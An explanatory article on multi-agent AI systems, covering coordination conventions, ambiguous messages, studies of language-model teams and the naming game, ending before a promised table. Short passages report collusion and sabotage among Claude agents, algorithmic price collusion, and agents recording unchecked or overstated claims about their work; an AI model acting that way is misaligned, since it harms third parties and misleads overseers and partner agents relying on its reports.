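# Societies of AI agents: how they coordinate and how they cope with ambiguous messages

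## What a society of agents is and what its members must agree on

A society of agents is a group of computer programs that act separately but whose results depend on one another's actions. Each agent chooses actions toward a goal. Huhns and Stephens, in *Multiagent Systems and Societies of Agents*, define an agent as "an active object with the ability to perceive, reason, and act". Most agents today run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, which lets it answer questions, write code and follow instructions. A developer turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or an ordering system, giving it some memory of what it has done, and letting it choose the next step.

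In November 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described a society of 1,000 such agents. The agents ran an early version of a language model from the company Anthropic and had general tools and a shared database. They reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check. Dozens of agents had written the first complete formal proof of the theorem, which Anthropic published in September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer model took 30 hours. A long formal proof consists of many smaller statements that build on one another, so an intermediate result in the wrong form is useless to the agent that needs it. The proof checker catches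 such mismatches, but much of the work that people give to agents has no such checker.

The idea of a society of agents is much older than language models. Push Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) traces it to discussions between Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Lab in the early 1970s. With their students, they had built a robot that looked at structures of children's blocks through cameras and copied them with a mechanical hand. They found that no single method was enough for this task. The robot could rarely make out a shape by vision alone; it also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. Minsky and Papert concluded that intelligence comes from many specialized processes working together, and Minsky published the full theory in *The Society of Mind* in 1986. His agents were about the size of a subroutine, and none was intelligent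 by itself. Researchers in distributed AI later used "agent" for larger programs, often owned by different organizations, that exchanged messages in formats fixed by their designers. Huhns and Stephens concede that a central solution is generally more efficient, and recommend distribution mainly where the problem or the data is already spread out. The latest societies are teams of language-model agents. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), these agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool with a well-defined input and output, but have trouble dealing with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

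### Coordination problems

Peers without a hierarchy have to settle many small matters that a manager would otherwise settle for them. Suppose two agents fill in the same delivery schedule, and each can write dates day-first or month-first. The entry 03/04 means 3 April in one format and March 4 in the other. Neither format is better, but the two agents need to use the same one. Each scores 1 if they match and 0 if they do not (agent A's score comes first in each cell):

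| | B writes day-first | B writes month-first |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes day-first** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A writes month-first** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This table has two stable solutions: both agents use the day-first format, or both use the month-first format. In either one, an agent that switched alone would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Game theorists call such a combination an equilibrium. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), puts it this way: "No one regrets his choice after he learns how the others chose."

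Nothing in the table favours one stable solution over the other. If A writes day-first with probability p and B does so with probability q, they match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When both choose at random, p and q are each 1/2, and they match half the time. A can't improve this by becoming consistent alone, because when q is 1/2 the chance of a match is 1/2 whatever p is. Larger groups do worse. If ten agents choose at random, the chance that all ten match is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 512. Many of these failures would also go unnoticed, because on 132 days of the year the day and the month are different numbers no greater than 12, so a date in the wrong format is still a valid date.

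Lewis defines a coordination problem by generalizing from eleven examples, including two people trying to meet, drivers choosing a side of the road, and campers who should each look for firewood in a different direction. In a coordination problem, two or more agents make interdependent choices, their interests mostly coincide, and there are at least two "proper coordination equilibria". A coordination equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody would have been better off if any one agent, himself or another, had acted differently. It is proper if each agent strictly prefers it to anything he could have reached by changing his own choice. Lewis requires at least two because agents can usually reach a single one without further help if they all understand the situation and choose sensibly.

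The agents' interests don't have to match perfectly. One agent could slightly prefer month-first dates and the problem would be the same, as long as a mismatch would be much worse for it than using another format. The agents also don't have to do the same thing. When a telephone call drops, one party should call back while the other waits. Similarly, when two agents need to edit one file, one should go first while the other waits.

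An agent's best choice in such a situation depends on how confident it is about what the others will do. In the date table, A should write day-first if it is more than 50% confident that B will. Unequal payoffs can raise that threshold considerably. With payoffs that Lewis uses, each agent would score 3 if both wrote day-first, 1 if both wrote month-first, 0 if only B wrote day-first, and −26 if only A did. A should then write day-first only if it is more than 90% confident that B will, even though a day-first match is the best outcome for both.

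### Conventions

Agents that exchange thousands of dates do not have to guess each time. Once a format has taken hold, whether through agreement, precedent or luck, each agent has a reason to keep to it because the others do. This is what Lewis means by a convention, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition in full. A regularity R in the behaviour of a population, in some recurring situation, is a convention if and only if these conditions hold and are common knowledge:

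- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would prefer that all conform to some other regularity, R′, provided that at least all but one did, where nobody could follow both R and R′ at once.

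Common knowledge means that everyone knows the conditions hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. In the date example, R is writing the day first and R′ is writing the month first. The convention is arbitrary because the group could have done as well with R′.

A convention differs from other regularities in that people follow it because they expect others to. Everyone eats and sleeps, but not for that reason, so these are not conventions. Two agents might both write month-first dates only because their training text made that format likely. Their dates would match, but neither agent's choice would depend on the other's, and neither would switch on joining a group that wrote day-first dates.

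Philosophers have criticized nearly every part of Lewis's definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Margaret Gilbert objects that sending thank-you notes after a dinner party may still be a convention in circles where few people do it. Tyler Burge argues that a language would still be conventional in an isolated society whose members believed it was the only possible language. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore attack the requirement of common knowledge. The objections of Burge, Binmore and Moore matter most to people who build agents, since it is hard to establish what one program knows about what another knows. A weaker definition avoids this difficulty by treating a convention as a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem, which each agent follows because it expects the others to. A builder can test for that from outside by changing what the other agents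 do and watching whether the agent changes with them.

### Ambiguous messages

Lewis's larger aim was to explain how language itself could rest on convention. But two agents can follow all the conventions of English and still misunderstand each other. Suppose a purchasing agent tells a warehouse agent to "send the large order by Friday". The message leaves at least three things open:

- **Which order.** The large order could be the one with the most items or the one with the highest value.
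- **Sent or delivered.** The goods might have to leave the warehouse by Friday, or reach the customer by Friday.
- **Which time zone.** If the warehouse is in Singapore and the buyer is in London, Friday ends eight hours earlier for the warehouse in winter.

A message or instruction is ambiguous if it supports more than one reading. Here, two options on each of three points make eight readings, so a warehouse agent that picked one at random would choose the intended one an eighth of the time.

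The warehouse agent can do better than that, because the readings overlap. Goods that arrive before Friday ends in Singapore have both left the warehouse and arrived by Friday, on either clock. Delivering one order that early therefore satisfies four of the eight readings, and the warehouse agent doesn't need to know which of the four the purchasing agent meant. This is a small example of tolerance of ambiguity, the ability of a society to keep working well when its members' messages are not exactly defined or when members read them differently. The tolerance is limited here, because delivering early doesn't settle which order to send.

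Designers can remove some ambiguity in advance. Huhns and Stephens separate the type of a message from its content. Among people, "I am cold" may be a statement, a request for a sweater or a demand for more heating. They argue that a protocol between agents should leave no doubt about a message's type, even when its content is ambiguous. Labelling the purchasing agent's message as a request would stop the warehouse agent from taking it as a report of something already arranged, though the label would not identify the order. They also recommend that agents express content using conventional rather than private meanings where possible, especially since new agents may join at any time.

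### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

If the warehouse ships the wrong order, both agents have failed at a task they shared. Other failures in a society of agents have different causes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by how far the agents' objectives coincide and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to fit their actions together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained one copy on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, which tell them to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. They failed because they followed different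 rules, each of which works well among drivers who share it. Forty runs of an old model are too little evidence to estimate real accident rates.

Conflict is harmful competition between agents whose goals or instructions clash. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This helps the user, but other diners find the restaurants full. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly different goals where another outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off.

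Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or defeats the purpose of keeping the agents separate. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues take as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted to collude. Programs that adjust to each other's prices may learn separately that undercutting a rival is unprofitable, so the higher margins do not show that the stations' programs sent each other messages.

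The distinction matters because the same remedy can have opposite effects. Agents that share a goal and can talk can easily solve the date problem by having one announce a format and the rest adopt it. Giving rival sellers a better channel, however, may only help them keep prices up. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems become more capable, while conflict and collusion may get worse. In 2026, Anthropic still found coordination failures, as well as collusion and sabotage, in experiments on groups of its own Claude agents.

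### Whether exact agreement is possible

Announcing a format works only if the other agents understand the announcement. The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised an old form of this problem about human language. People could not have created language by agreement, because they would have needed some language in which to agree. Lewis answers that conventions can arise without any agreement. A software designer can instead write the definitions down and give every agent the same copy.

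Minsky rejected that solution for the mind. "We want to bypass the need for dispersed but consistent symbol definitions," he wrote in 1977, and he proposed several ways for agents to affect one another without such definitions. Singh concludes from Minsky's work that misunderstandings between agents are unavoidable, so people must find ways to build societies that tolerate some vagueness and ambiguity in the agents' thoughts as well as their messages.

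Singh gives two reasons for this, and the second applies better to today's agents. The first is that Minsky's agents have no agreed convention for what their symbols mean. Minsky thought this problem was worst for very simple agents, because the fewer things an agent does, the less likely it is that anything in another agent corresponds to them. Language-model agents are not that simple, and they start with a large shared vocabulary. The second reason is that meanings are themselves unstable. Minsky thought that putting a thought into words simplifies it and removes part of its context, so some ambiguity would remain even between agents with the same dictionary. The "large order" message is ambiguous in this way, even though both agents know every word in it.

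Singh's conclusion can therefore be tested on today's agents. If common training and strict message formats prevent nearly all serious misreadings, then Minsky was right about his tiny agents, but the lesson does not carry over to current ones. If serious misreadings persist even among agents that share a language and a goal, designers will have to plan for them with more than better definitions.

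## Deciding whether to use several agents and how to divide the work

The surest way to avoid misread messages is to send fewer of them, and an agent that works alone sends none. A builder who still wants several agents can arrange them in three basic ways. Independent agents work in parallel without contact, and a program collects their results. Peers exchange messages and decide among themselves who does what. In a managed team, one agent assigns the work, checks the results and combines them. The best choice depends mostly on whether the task can be split into separate parts, whether the agents have to change the same files, whether each step depends on the one before, and how much the messages cost.

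### Separable parts and sequential steps

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with the three kinds of team and with a hybrid, in which members of a managed team can also message each other. They ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total budget of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The table gives one agent's average success rate on five of the six sets, and the relative change with each kind of team.

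| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Peers | Managed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

Financial analysis gained most because the agents could research its parts separately. One agent read news about regulation, another read company filings, a third assessed the effects on operations, and the manager combined the findings. The Minecraft tasks have few parts that can be done separately. To make a diorite wall, a lone agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks of the stone on a grid and crafts the wall. In a managed team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third did the crafting.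 Kim and colleagues scored the two sets of tasks as almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), so complexity alone is a poor guide to whether a team will help.

A lone agent averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning per task, while peers averaged 26.1 and a managed team averaged 27.7. Every arrangement had the same total token budget, so agents that used tokens on messages had fewer left for the task. This is a fair test for a builder with a fixed budget, but it understates what a team can do for someone who would pay more to finish sooner. The independent agents were also at a disadvantage because the program that collected their results joined them without comparing them. A vote or a test at that point would probably have helped.

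Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and managed teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that results from poor coordination, not ratios of failure rates. Independent agents failed 63% of the time and lone agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.

The study also offers a rule of thumb: add agents only where a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. The rule comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standardized units. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which converts to a success rate of about 45%. This threshold is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and Kim and colleagues rely only on the direction of the 0.236 effect, not its size, after allowing for similarities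 between results on the same set of tasks. The rule fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set that they checked separately. On office tasks, however, groups of peer agents did slightly better than single agents that already succeeded 63% of the time. It therefore makes sense to consider first whether the parts of a task are separable, and to use the single agent's score as a second check.

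### When the parts should not be agents

A job can have several parts without needing several agents. Bryson, in *Where Should Complexity Go?*, argues that a part should be an agent only when communication with it is slow, resource-intensive or unreliable, as it often is between distant computers. Otherwise it should be a module, a piece of a program that has its own data and skills but acts under a central plan. A single designer who controls all the parts can write down which part has priority in each situation and debug the result with ordinary software tools.

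Negotiation between the modules would have to finish before the decision is due and take less work to build than the list of priorities. Bryson thinks it rarely saves work when the modules differ. The designer must first describe each module in terms that all the others can use, which takes about as much effort as writing the priorities directly. Negotiation makes more sense among copies of the same program that differ only in which machine they run on or whom they represent, since they can use a common measure such as money.

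More communication can also make a group perform worse. Bryson simulated 16 primates with a goal of spending 14% of their time grooming each other. In one version, a groomer signalled its partner to hold still while grooming it. In another, the groomer also sent the signal while approaching. The earlier signal did not significantly reduce the time the animals spent approaching each other, and they groomed less.

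Bryson wrote before language models, which can describe themselves to each other in English with little help from a designer. This weakens the argument about effort, but negotiating in English still takes time, and an agent can still misread a message. The argument also fits Anthropic's observation that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, because an agent used that way is close to being one of Bryson's modules.

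### A search for faults with 45 agents

Looking for software faults suits parallel agents, because an agent that misses a fault does not spoil the others' searches. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with 45 agents running on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they shared a forum and were given the same prompt and the same 15 open-source projects to search for security faults. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which faults were new and valid. The group found 266 faults, while independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21.

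The coordinating group found more than twelve times as many faults as the independent agents, but it used 27 million tokens to their 6.5 million, so it found about three times as many per token. It could also search anywhere, and roughly half of the faults it found lay outside the core directories to which Anthropic had directed the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per fault. A direct test would give independent agents 27 million tokens and all of the code. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a coordinating group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 faults.

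The two searches had only 12 faults in common, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. It probably missed many others in the same directories. A builder who wants good coverage has reason to run both kinds of search. The group's strength was that its agents could go wherever faults seemed easiest to find. They also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of fault, which may explain part of the gain, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the wider search area.

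### Building on the same files

Agents depend on one another much more when they build something together. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a browser-based text fantasy game. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tried five Claude models and three kinds of prompt. The basic prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form (such as programmers, artists and play testers), and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

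Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposals to change the common version of the code) that the agents merged. It also measured code sharing, which is the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight on files to which the agent contributed more. An agent that wrote all of every file it touched would score 0, and one that wrote a tenth of each would score 0.9.

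Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged few of their pull requests and did much worse in larger groups. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few of them. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they avoided conflicts largely because the typical agent did almost all the work on its files itself. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share of their pull requests while also working on each other's files.

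Even after merging, the games did not run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were baffling. The three prompts led to similar results, so appointing a chief executive was not enough to give a group useful management. Working in separate files is sensible when the files are independent. But a game's map, fights and inventory have to fit together, and low code sharing may mean that no agent is making sure they do.

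*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure of success. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents must each add one feature to the same open-source program. The features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks their reference solutions conflict in the code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent is also given both features to add.

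OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 48% of the tasks when it worked alone and 28% when it worked in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 47% alone and 26% in pairs. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. People can divide these tasks well. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten under the same constraints. Even when each agent could write its own feature, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

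The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between their edits. Conflicts occurred in 29% of cases when an agent sent a plan in the first turn, compared with 52% otherwise. But messages did not significantly raise the success rate, because the agents discussed where to edit more than what the code should do. In one task, two agents extended a function that groups items, such as users by city. The first was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different places, which should be off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages, with over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and files. The second agent described the option as on by default, and neither agent corrected this.

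Both models are more than a year old, and later results are better. *Relic* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. One agent succeeded on 26, two ordinary peers on 13, and two peers organized by Relic's own method on 28. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to show that two agents beat one, but the rise from 13 to 28 shows that the way designers organize a pair can determine whether it does as well as a single agent. Some newer models also use messages better. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026), three of 13 models gained clearly from a message board.

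### Where to cut, and how often

Dividing the work well can remove much of the agents' need to communicate. The method in *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) divides a programming project so that files that depend closely on each other stay together. On one set of projects, the resulting code passed 68.1% of the tests, 11.3 percentage points more than when a single agent worked through the files in order. The work took 442 seconds instead of 800 and cost $0.18 instead of $0.25. A simple split by file, which ignored these dependencies, cost $0.36, took as long as the single agent and raised the pass rate by only about one point. Its agents wrote parts that did not fit together and had to rewrite them.

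However the designer divides the work, some pieces will still depend on others. If one agent renames a field while another writes code that uses the old name, their changes can merge without a conflict and still not work. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes to treat this as a scheduling problem. Each piece of work comes with a list of the code it will change, agents that run at the same time get pieces that do not overlap, and an agent that changes an interface merges its work before the agents that rely on it. The plan has to be made before the agents start because they work in seconds, and a warning about a clash may arrive too late to prevent the damage.

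The number of agents also matters. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, and more per agent in larger teams. Eight may not be the best number, because total cost rises with every added agent and tokens per agent do not measure quality. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test for agents that act through a body such as a robot's, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Success rates for strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable, while one weak model's rate fell from 16.9% to 7.7%. Limits on team size measured with older models may therefore be too low for current ones.

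### Whether to blame the task, the agents or the design

Kim and colleagues attribute failure mainly to a mismatch between the team and the task, and Khatua and colleagues to the agents' poor ability to coordinate. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues give more weight to how people design the teams. With six expert annotators, they studied records from seven popular frameworks for building teams of language-model agents and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: flaws in the specification and design of the system, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Their full collection has 1,642 records, and the frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. In one case, changing only the workflow raised success by 9.4%.

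*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classifies failures using this list and attributes 32.3% of them to misalignment between agents. Repeating a step that an agent had already completed accounts for 15.7%, and withholding information for only 0.8%. On these figures, better messages alone would leave most failures in place. The list also has gaps. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the records of Cemri and colleagues come from teams with a common manager and workspace. Agents with different owners and private data can fail in other ways, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

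The two studies also report different losses on software tasks. Kim and colleagues found that teams lost between 2% and 15% of a single agent's success rate, while pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents in CooperBench lost over 40%. The teams in the first study repaired one reported problem at a time, whereas each CooperBench pair had to deliver two overlapping features from separate copies of the code. Kim and colleagues also used only 20 software tasks per combination, so each result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Their teams that exchanged messages did better overall than silent ones, unlike the pairs in CooperBench, but those teams also used the messages to check results.

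None of the three explanations covers all of this evidence. The human pairs' success shows that CooperBench tasks are divisible, so the structure of the task cannot be the main reason agents fail at them. Relic improved with an unchanged model, which supports Cemri and colleagues' explanation. But in Anthropic's game trials, the prompts made little difference and the model made a large one, as Khatua and colleagues would expect. At crafting in Minecraft, every form of team that Kim and colleagues tried did worse than a lone agent. A better model or workflow is worth trying when the work has separable parts, but a single agent should handle work that is a chain of short steps.

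### Teams that run for months

Experiments have to last longer than a few hours to show what happens when agents must rely on old records. In the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, 27 agents work eight hours a day and spend one to three weeks on each goal. They have their own virtual computers, a group chat, email and shared documents. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the project as an outside observer.

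After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when the file grows too long. It starts the next session from this summary, so it may repeat work if the summary leaves something out. A more serious problem is that the summary may keep a note such as "I checked the document thoroughly" but omit the doubts that should have gone with it. Other agents can then copy the mistake into their own documents and base decisions on it.

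The agents know about the problem and respond by writing more. They produce guides for newcomers but do not direct newcomers to them, and they record lessons that they later have to learn again. They can now search the Village's history, but they still do not use the old records routinely. The Village has no comparison group, so we cannot tell from it how often a lone agent would make the same mistakes. Still, it suggests that anyone building a long-running team should make an agent or program responsible for getting the right record to whoever needs it next.

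### Signs that a division of work is failing

The clearest sign that a task doesn't need several agents is that one agent with the same budget does as well as the team. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes a fuller comparison that builders can copy: one agent, two agents that take turns in the same workspace, and two that work at the same time. It also lets each agent test its own part. If the parts pass separately but fail together, the problem is in how the work was divided or coordinated, and better coding will not solve it.

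Several other signs appear while the team is still working:

- **Unmerged changes pile up.** The agents are probably editing the same things without a plan. A high merge rate is reassuring only if someone has also tested the combined product.
- **Questions replace plans.** In CooperBench, pairs whose edits did not conflict sent about two plans for every question, and pairs whose edits did conflict sent 1.3. Questions are probably a symptom of trouble here, so forbidding them would not help.
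- **Agents ignore what their partners are doing.** Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed pairs and put 42% of the failures down to an agent that carried on as if its partner's clearly announced work did not exist.
- **Agents make claims that nobody can check.** Broken or uncheckable promises explained another 32% of those failures. An agent that reports a change should include the changed lines or a test result.
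- **Agents contradict each other.** Kim and colleagues found that contradictory text typically made up 2.3% of the agents' reasoning in successful runs and 8.1% in failed ones.
- **Several agents do the same work.** They may have lost track of what the team has finished, or they may be copies of one model that all made the same choice.
- **Agents keep undoing each other's changes.** Their instructions may contradict each other, and then no division of the work will help until someone changes the instructions.

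## Establishing a shared convention

Even when agents divide their work well, they must use the same names, formats and units wherever their parts connect. If one agent stores customers in a field named "client" and another looks for a field named "buyer", the second agent finds nothing. The builder can pick a name and write it into every agent's instructions, or let the agents settle on one as they work.

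Imposing a convention is easy when one person controls all the agents and knows in advance what they will need to name. Otherwise, somebody has to foresee every case, send the rule to every agent and update them all when it changes. Agents that belong to different companies may have no common authority to issue the rule. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, give the example of robots exploring a distant planet or the deep sea, whose designers can't define every convention beforehand.

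Letting a convention emerge requires no foresight or authority, but the agents make mistakes while they search for one, and the builder gives up control of the result. The group may settle on a poor name or on several names, and a few stubborn agents may be able to change the name later. Researchers have studied these risks mainly with a simple game.

### The naming game

In the minimal naming game, N agents have to agree on a name for one object. Each agent starts with an empty list of words. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, one as the speaker and one as the hearer, and they follow these rules:

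1. The speaker utters a word chosen at random from its list. If its list is empty, it invents a word.
2. If the hearer has that word on its list, the game is a success, and both agents delete all their other words.
3. If the hearer does not have the word, the game is a failure, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

Here is one possible run with four agents. The last four columns show each agent's list after the game.

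| Game | Speaker → hearer | Word | Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | client (new) | failure | client | client | – | – |
| 2 | C → D | buyer (new) | failure | client | client | buyer | buyer |
| 3 | B → C | client | failure | client | client | buyer, client | buyer |
| 4 | D → A | buyer | failure | client, buyer | client | buyer, client | buyer |
| 5 | C → A | client | success | client | client | client | buyer |
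| 6 | A → D | client | failure | client | client | client | buyer, client |
| 7 | D → B | client | success | client | client | client | client |

Chance played a large part in game 5. If C had picked "buyer" from its list, A and C would both have kept only "buyer", and that word would have been ahead, three agents to one. No agent compared the merits of the two words or knew how many others used them.

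The agents are certain to agree eventually. From any position, one agent could happen to speak twice to each of the others, using the same word every time. The first game adds the word to the hearer's list if it is missing, and the second makes the hearer delete every other word. This sequence takes 2(N − 1) games, or six for four agents, and always has at least some small probability p of happening next. The chance that the group still disagrees after k stretches of that length is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

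In practice, agreement comes much sooner than this argument suggests. Baronchelli and colleagues found that the number of games needed for N agents to agree grows roughly as N^1.5. A group of 400 therefore needs about eight times as many games as a group of 100, or twice as many per agent. The agents first invent about N/2 different words, which spread and compete while most games fail. Late in the process, the success rate rises steeply. The rise is sharper in larger groups, so a large group can seem far from agreement shortly before reaching it.

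*A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) explains that small changes to the rules can greatly affect whether agents agree on a word and how quickly. If agents delete their other words after too few of their successes, two or more words survive indefinitely. If only the hearer deletes words, the time to agreement grows at the usual rate, so a speaker can broadcast a word to all its neighbours without waiting for replies. If only the speaker deletes words, agreement takes much longer.

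### Language models playing the game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether language models could form conventions in a similar game. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and all the agents in a group used the same model. In the main experiment, a program randomly paired agents from a group of 24, and each agent chose one of ten letters without seeing its partner's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Before choosing, each agent saw both players' choices and the points from its last five games. Its instructions described a two-player game and did not mention a larger group.

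Groups running on each model settled on a single letter, and all except the Llama 2 groups did so by population round 15. A population round is a number of games proportional to the size of the group (N). Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents took about as many rounds, so their total number of games grew roughly in proportion to N, more slowly than N^1.5. The growth was probably slower because the agents chose from a fixed list and did not have to eliminate N/2 inventions. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), models that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times as fast as the classical game, although one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not reach agreement in one of its three runs.

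These conditions make coordination easy because each agent learns at once whether it matched its partner and what its partner chose. An agent working on a real task may not discover for hours that another agent uses a different field name, and by then both may have done a lot of work that relies on the mistake.

### How a group can favour a name that no agent favours

Some letters won far more often than others, though each should win about equally often if they were interchangeable. In some cases, most agents chose the winning letter from the start, as Llama 3 agents did with A when they could choose from the whole alphabet. But groups also favoured particular letters when their members had no measurable preference at first.

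Flint Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause by giving agents only two letters to choose from, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with a fair coin, yet groups settled on M in all 40 runs. Llama 3 agents with no history chose M slightly less often than Q (2,435 times in 5,000), but their groups also settled on M in all 40 runs. Groups settled on M in 36 of 40 runs with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. The Claude result could be chance, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

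The bias came from how the agents responded to mixed results. In its second game, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always kept a letter that had matched (99.4% of the time) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%), whichever letter it had used. In the third game, it favoured M. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Across the likely histories, M's share of choices rose to 56% in the third game. Agents then met M more often, remembered more matches on it and chose it more often still, until they stopped using Q.

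Testing one agent with an empty history won't reveal this bias, so a builder has to test with realistic histories or run the whole group several times. Group size matters too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds a bias to the two-name game by making an agent with both names on its list choose one of them with a fixed probability other than one half. In simulations of this kind by Flint Ashery and colleagues, even a small bias decided which name won.

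*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes follow-up work with simulated agents by Flint and colleagues. Above a certain size, every group that agreed settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. Small trials might therefore produce different winners even when large groups of the same agents always settle on the same one.

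### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

A committed minority is a set of agents that always use a different name from the rest, whatever their partners do. In the two-name naming game, it can convert everyone else once it exceeds about 10% of the group, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017). The threshold lies between 10% and 40% when agents differ in how committed they are. *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (Thompson, Szymanski and Lim, 2014) shows that the time to convert the group grows only with the logarithm of its size above the threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group practically never changes if the minority is too small. Longer memories raise the threshold, but it stays well below half the group in the calculations of *Network resilience* (2020), even when agents remember more than 100 games.

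The best-known test on people gave a figure in the same range. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes how 194 people in ten groups first agreed on a name for a face. Computer-controlled players, making up between 15% and 35% of each group, then joined and kept using another name. The threshold for changing the group's choice was about 25%. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) compares this with estimates from outside the laboratory, which run from 0.3% for changes in English and Spanish usage to nearly 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership. The outside estimates are harder to interpret because nobody controlled how many people were committed.

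Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups of language-model agents in complete agreement on Q or M and then introduced agents committed to the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of these committed agents that overturned the convention.

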